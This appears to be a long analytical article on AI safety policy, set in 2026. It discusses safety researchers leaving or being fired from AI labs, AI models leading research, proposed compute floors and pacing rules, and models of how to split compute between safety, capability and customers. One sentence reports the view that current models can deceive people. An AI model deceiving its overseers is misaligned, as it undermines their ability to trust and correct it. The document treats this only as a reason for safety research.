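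Researchers continued to leave AI companies in 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February and wrote that he had often seen how hard it was to act on the company's values. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, left OpenAI and warned that it was designing its models to hold users' attention to the detriment of their wellbeing.

Other people moved towards protective work. After that summer's incidents with AI agents, Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, more people than Glass.ai had counted as safety staff in the whole company. Only some of their work can lower the chance of a catastrophe. Better security makes a dangerous model harder to steal, while reliability and privacy mainly benefit customers. Because the engineers came from product teams, the move probably delayed new features more than it delayed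 more capable models.

### Whether to join a capability laboratory

People who worry about AI have long disagreed about whether to work for the companies that build it. In Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan says that being at the frontier lets the company run safety experiments on the strongest models and gives it a platform to call for regulation. He doubts that anyone would take Anthropic's warnings seriously if it stopped training such models while others continued.

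Kaplan was explaining why Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development if it could not make its models safe. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, accepts that one company's pause might achieve little while its rivals release dangerous models. But he objects that voluntary promises were meant to lead to binding rules, and that the company most committed to safety has now shown it can't be relied on to keep its promises. This also matters to researchers choosing an employer, because the safety policy that led them to join a company may change while they work there.

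A commenter on Finke's analysis takes the opposite view to Kaplan's, arguing that nothing the companies' safety teams do could prevent human extinction. The commenter thinks the world would be slightly safer without these teams because it would be easier to persuade governments to shut the companies down.

The two positions depend on different estimates of the same quantities. If the safety teams together lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and strict regulation would lower it by 20, the teams do more harm than good only if they make such regulation more than 5 percentage points less likely. The commenter thinks the teams' research achieves nothing, so they do net harm if they provide any false reassurance. Kaplan thinks a safety-minded company makes regulation more likely, so he sees both effects as beneficial. There is little evidence about the effect on regulation.

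The risk that safety research will also advance capability is a weaker reason to avoid it. While safety researchers are so scarce, these spillovers would have to be very large to cancel the benefit of a recruit's safety work. Someone who takes a capability job has no comparable benefit to offset the harm, so she can defend the job only by what she might do with her influence, or by how much more careful she is than the person the company would otherwise have hired.

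Influencing a company from the inside doesn't always take many people. Mint's column notes that one person was the main author of the long document setting out how Anthropic's models should behave. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80000 Hours argues that employees can also change a company by objecting, or by resigning and speaking out. He attributes this power partly to the companies' fear of losing staff who come to see them as the villains.

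One of his examples is a federal AI law that Anthropic had drafted and was circulating privately. The draft would have let the government halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary convinced a single court that the danger was imminent. After heavy criticism online, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that limited state laws, although it had not agreed to let states halt training themselves. The criticism seems to have had some effect, but much of it came from people outside the company.

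People who apply pressure from inside take risks. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He says the company told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Balesni says the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies leaking anything, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

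OpenAI says that all three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. In its statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it also promises to keep working with outside evaluators. It has not described the breach in detail, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. The three wrote to OpenAI's safety committees that the dismissals had already made former colleagues afraid to speak openly, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. If so, the companies' safety staff have lost some of the influence Wiblin describes, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

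Outside experts have also been moving into AI companies. In June 2026, Hashim reported in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that several economists and philosophers had left universities for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including Charles Jones, whose models of safety spending appear throughout this subject. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who joined OpenAI, argues that decisions inside the companies will shape AI more than most people realise and that nobody can understand them from outside. Hashim worries that the companies are hiring the people best able to criticise them. He compares these experts to officials who move between a regulator and the industry it regulates, whose judgment may shift without their noticing.

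METR's investigation suggests that the two kinds of job depend on each other. The evaluators needed people at OpenAI to explain what had happened, and the public needed evaluators who did not work for OpenAI. A safety researcher considering an offer would do well to ask how much computing power her team controls, whether she may publish unwelcome results, and which outside organisations she may talk to. A public promise of computing power was not enough for the Superalignment team.

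## When computing power is the scarce input

As AI systems take over more of the research, dividing researchers between capability and safety increasingly means dividing computing power, or compute. The same chips can also serve paying customers, so both kinds of research compete with that use.

Companies can reassign chips much faster than they can reassign scientists, who need years to change fields. In a registration statement quoted in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, customers and internal use. In principle, such a company could triple the share it devotes to safety almost at once. It can't enlarge the pool that quickly, because it buys most of its compute under multi-year contracts, well before it uses the chips.

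### AI systems as researchers

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work Claude led, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the company's research and development Claude had led. The figure doesn't measure how much faster the research goes or how good it is.

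Experiments on set tasks provide somewhat better evidence. According to the economics newsletter Noahpinion, Anthropic's researchers found that their models now significantly outperform people at speeding up the training of an AI model when both have the same fixed amount of time. In another Anthropic project, AI systems did better than people at proposing and testing hypotheses about an open problem in AI safety. In both cases, Anthropic was evaluating its own products. A fixed time limit also favours whoever works fastest, and people might catch up if they had longer.

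Capability results are easier to check than safety results. A faster training run can be measured directly, but a safety method that works on today's models may fail on a stronger one. If AI systems improve more quickly at work with a clear score, automation will speed up capability work more than safety work, even if the two keep the same shares of compute. Judging the systems' output would then require experienced safety researchers, who are already scarce.

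### Reserving compute for customers and safety

One option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is to set two legal minimums for how a company uses its compute. For example, the company would have to use at least 70 percent to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. It could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to non-profit organisations. The group assumes that by-products of the safety work would help capability as much as another 5 percent of compute would.

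The customer floor slows capability research while letting the company keep earning money. It would slow AI even without the safety floor, and at 100 percent it would amount to a pause. Under the safety floor, some of the compute the company can no longer use for capability research goes to safety work. Unlike OpenAI's 20 percent pledge, these floors would also apply to compute the company adds later.

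The AI Futures Project says the US government could introduce the floors fairly soon. Eventually, it would prefer to have independent assessors estimate each company's risk, with a legal limit on the total risk. A company could then advance whenever it had good evidence that doing so was safe, and it would have a reason to choose safer designs even if they cost more to run.

### What the extra time would be for

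Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues for slowing capability work so that safety work can catch up. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying the dangers of those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can do both, and he believes an extra year or two of research on them would greatly reduce the risk. According to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, he would use the time for more careful operations, alignment, interpretability and testing.

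Slowing down doesn't by itself create any safety research, since a company could use all the freed compute to serve customers. Amodei says companies must use the time wisely, but his plan relies on evaluators inside the companies and on coordination between companies and governments, rather than on a minimum share of compute for safety.

His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), adds a speed limit to his proposals for legislation. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. The rule would restrict which AI systems do the research, not how much compute they get. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), welcomes the idea but estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Anthropic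 has committed to trying a 14-day wait, which would delay full automation by about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout.

Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research and development. He also thinks making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the United States could slow down alone without losing its lead over China. In the newsletter post *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

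A formula in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* shows how far apart these positions are. Gan assumes that a one-year pause at the start of the dangerous stretch, with 5 percent of compute going to safety, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. The formula then gives about 18 percent for a two-year pause and about 5 percent for a four-year pause. So Amodei could be right that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk, and Lifland could also be right that making it very small would take much longer. If safety research were half as productive and the starting risk were the same, even a two-year pause would leave a risk of about 41 percent.

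### Who should give up the compute

In his allocation paper, Gan follows one laboratory from the point where AI fully automates software engineering to the point where it beats top experts at almost every mental task. He assumes the laboratory starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. With this split, the period lasts 18 months. The laboratory's total compute doubles every six months. Halving the capability share slows research at any given moment to about 71 percent of its speed under the original split and delays the end of the period by 4.1 months.

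Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers every later hazard by the same percentage. Half of this learning needs no reserved compute, because the laboratory also learns by studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Writing s for the safety share, the speed of learning relative to the starting split is

y = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/0.05)

Doubling safety's share of compute from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth, and using all the compute for safety makes learning about 2.7 times as fast.

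A regulator who wants more safety research must take compute from customers or from capability research. Gan compares the two options by the value of the services customers lose. He assumes that the value of services rises with the square root of the compute customers get, so cutting their share from 45 to 35.2 percent reduces that value by 11.5 percent. In his main example, the regulator accepts a loss of this size. If the regulator takes all the compute from customers, the safety share rises to 14.8 percent and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent, while every new level of capability still arrives on schedule.

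From there, the regulator could take one more percentage point from either source. Taking it from capability research lowers the hazard by 25 percent more than taking it from the other source, because with these numbers the extra time for learning outweighs the longer exposure to state risk. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the end of the stretch, when capability research stops and releases its compute. The harm from the second delay depends on how much of the released compute customers can use.

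| Where one more percentage point comes from | Cut in cumulative hazard | Services lost | Cut for each 1% of services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 1.26% | 0.026 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use all the released compute | 0.041 | 2.11% | 0.019 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use none of it | 0.041 | 1.18% | 0.035 |

The services lost are a percentage of what customers would have received during the 18 months at the starting split.

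If customers can use all the released compute, their share jumps to 95 percent at the end, and each month of delay postpones that jump. Taking compute from customers now then sacrifices less than taking it from capability research. If customers can use none of the released compute, their share goes back to 45 percent, so they lose much less from delay, and taking compute from capability research sacrifices less. The two options sacrifice the same amount when customers would end up with 63.5 percent.

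The threshold of 63.5 percent depends heavily on the starting split. Once capability research uses more than about 64 percent of compute, taking a percentage point from it causes so little delay that it is the better source of safety compute, regardless of what customers can use later. Gan calculates from Anthropic's registration statement that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, leaving at least 73 percent for other uses. He therefore concludes that extra safety compute should come from slowing capability work. But the 73 percent also includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so capability research's share could be below 64 percent. In 2025, other uses accounted for at least 62 percent, a lower bound just under the 64 percent limit.

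The result depends even more on how the model values services. If their value rose with the fourth root of compute instead of the square root, the threshold would be 240 percent. No customer share can be that high, so capability research would always be the better source of compute. If their value rose with compute to the power 0.75, the threshold would be 43 percent, and the compute should come from customers even if they could use none of the released compute. Gan calls this a choice about how to value services, and no data settle it.

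The larger the sacrifice, the stronger the case for taking compute from capability research rather than from customers, because each further cut hurts customers more when they have little compute left. In the baseline, taking it from capability research does less harm once the accepted loss of services passes about 30 percent, even if customers could use everything that research later releases. A regulator might reasonably leave capability research alone to get a little more safety work, but would probably have to slow it down to get much more.

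### Early or late safety work

In this example, the timing of safety research matters more than whether its compute comes from customers or from capability research. Suppose the laboratory gives safety 25.8 percent of its compute until capability has risen 30 percent of the way, which takes about a year, and then returns to 5 percent. Customers lose the same total value as under the constant 14.8 percent share, but the chance of catastrophe falls to 52 percent instead of 57.7 percent. Adjusting the share in twelve steps lowers the chance to 51 percent. Also taking compute from capability research would lower it by less than one further percentage point.

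Customers lose less when safety work is done early, because the laboratory then has less compute and its models are worse. The knowledge gained early also protects against almost all of the hazard, three quarters of which, at full speed, comes in the last three months. The share of compute used for safety falls by four fifths, but total compute grows eightfold, so the laboratory ends with about 55 percent more safety compute than it started with.

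If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the twelve-step rule lowers it to 14 percent. In both cases, Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause would remove about the same proportion of the cumulative hazard, and the rule then removes about 49 percent of that hazard. The second result therefore doesn't independently support the first.

All these percentages describe scenarios built on judgments. The 75 and 40 percent figures come from the AI Futures Project, which offers them only as examples and says it is highly uncertain how hard alignment will be. Its 40 percent refers to a system in which assessors limit each company's risk. Gan assumes that a one-year pause would achieve the same result, which implies that safety research is quite productive. By a rough calculation, if safety research were half as productive and the risk at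 full speed were still 75 percent, the twelve-step rule would leave a risk of about 63 percent, and if it were a tenth as productive, about 73 percent.

The growth models give nearly the opposite advice on timing. When γ is high enough, the planners in Jones's and Aschenbrenner's models move people into safety as society gets richer, whereas the regulator in Gan's model lowers safety compute relative to customer compute as the stretch goes on. He traces the difference to three assumptions:

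- **The value of services.** In the growth models, people who are already rich lose little by giving up some consumption. Gan's regulator has a fixed budget of services to give up, and a unit of services counts the same at every date however many services customers already have.
- **The end of the danger.** His baseline has no hazard after the 18 months, so knowledge gained near the end has little left to protect against. The danger in the growth models has no fixed end.
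- **How safety research grows.** Learning in his model depends on the safety share, not the amount, while 5 percent of a larger total is worth more to customers. In the growth models, the number of safety scientists matters.

A society could follow both kinds of advice, because the growth models cover centuries and Gan's model covers a year and a half. It could raise the safety share over several decades as it gets richer, and still do most of the safety work on a particular technology before that technology's most dangerous months.

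The AI Futures Project poses a more direct challenge. It thinks time is most valuable late, when moving too fast is most dangerous and smarter AI systems can help with alignment. It criticises its own compute floors because fixed shares gain most of their time while models are still relatively weak. Gan's equations support this criticism. If the floors left the equivalent of 10 percent of compute for capability research, they would delay the end of the stretch by about ten months. About nine of those months would come in the first half of the rise in capability, which accounts for only a quarter of the hazard at full speed.

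If stronger models make safety research more productive, doing it later can become the better choice, but in Gan's model this requires productivity to rise more than about threefold over the period. Amodei's comparison with bacteria suggests an even larger rise since 2023, though he gives no number and the next 18 months may be different. The baseline also assumes that knowledge keeps its full value as models improve, which fits human feedback but not all earlier safety research.

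### Why a guarantee needs a minimum productivity

A rule that fixes compute shares determines when new models arrive but leaves the risk uncertain. A government might prefer to cap the risk itself. The AI Futures Project suggests, as an example, a limit of 1 percent a month for each company, which it admits is enormously high. By comparison, the American aviation regulator allows a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours.

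A government may also promise a deadline, so that a foreign rival can't overtake its companies while they wait. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan allows each level of capability to arrive at most 12 months late. His argument that nobody can guarantee both promises without knowing something about safety research has four steps:

1. The final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month without any safety knowledge. The ceiling for three companies together is 0.0492 a month. Safety knowledge must therefore cut the hazard by a factor of about 57, which takes almost six halvings.
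2. At the productivity he assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months even if the laboratory uses all its compute for safety. The laboratory needs at least 17.2 months in total.
3. The deadline allows 30 months, which is 18 at full speed plus the 12 months of delay.
4. If safety research is less than about 57 percent as productive as he assumes, the laboratory can't learn enough in 30 months, even if it does no capability research.

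If the true productivity is a fraction *a* of the one he assumes, the minimum time is 17.2/*a* months, or about 34 months at half the assumed productivity and 172 at a tenth. The time grows without limit as *a* approaches zero, so a government that can't rule out a very small *a* can't guarantee both promises, whatever rule it writes. Pausing, slowing down or working in a different order doesn't help, because the laboratory still has to learn the same amount.

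The laboratory must also develop the technology, so passing this test isn't enough. Gan finds a plan that lets the laboratory keep both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as he assumes. For a year the laboratory uses all its compute for safety. By then it has four times as much compute, so it can follow its original development schedule with 12.5 percent of its compute, where it would have needed 50 percent at the start. It uses the rest for safety. If safety research is only 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years.

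If safety research is as productive as he assumes, a learning phase of seven and a half months is enough, and customers lose about 4 percent of five years' services. Better evidence about how productive safety research is would therefore be very valuable to customers as well as regulators.

The reasoning holds for any strict ceiling, but the 57 and 69 percent are fractions of a number nobody has measured, so a government can't use them to judge whether its promises are safe to make. Judging that would require measuring how much particular safety projects lower the hazard. Until then, a government should decide in advance which promise it will break if safety research goes badly. It would have to either accept more risk to meet the deadline or keep to the ceiling and possibly let a rival catch up.

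### Checking what the compute is used for

Minimum shares of compute for safety research or for serving customers work only if someone can check how companies use their chips. Cloud providers can tell whether chips are training a model or serving one, so a customer minimum is easier to enforce than a safety minimum. But the AI Futures Project points out that a laboratory could evade a customer minimum by selling computing time to an outside firm that generates training data and sends it back. The group proposes banning companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data, and giving auditors nearly the same access as employees.

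Separating safety research from capability research is much harder, since most projects will probably be a mixture. The AI Futures Project therefore wants auditors to check that companies publish everything they do with the computing power they set aside for safety. A company that passed off capability research as safety research would then use up its own computing power and give the results to its competitors. But companies won't want to use their best code in experiments they have to publish, so they may learn less about their strongest models from the safety research.

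The group would start with a safety floor of about 5 percent of compute, low enough to do little harm if companies used all of it for capability, and raise it to about 25 percent once the rules seem to work. This is a sensible way to find out how much safety research a floor produces. The White House Accord would not test this because, as Gan notes, it reserves no compute for safety.

Spillovers from honest safety research also matter more once safety work is no longer scarce. Under the proposed floors, safety gets five times as much compute as capability, so even a small spillover per chip adds a lot to capability research. Gan's equations imply that cutting capability research from 50 to 5 percent of compute would delay the end of the stretch by about 15 months. The spillover the AI Futures Project assumes would cancel about five of those months.

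Gan also tests how much a regulator loses by fixing the shares before knowing how safety research works. He compares 13 possibilities, which differ in how productive the research is, whether its results carry over to stronger models and whether it also advances capability. When it doesn't advance capability, the best fixed shares leave a risk within 0.28 percentage points of what the regulator could have achieved with full knowledge. When it does, and customers can later use all the released compute, the gap can reach 5.9 points in his main example. Customers then lose less from safety work because it brings them better models sooner, so the regulator could have given it a larger share.

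In these tests, learning whether safety research has spillovers improves the division of compute more than learning whether it is productive. But productivity largely determines how much danger remains. In the case with weak productivity, spillovers and knowledge that loses value on stronger models, the chance of catastrophe is 98 percent even under the shares he recommends.
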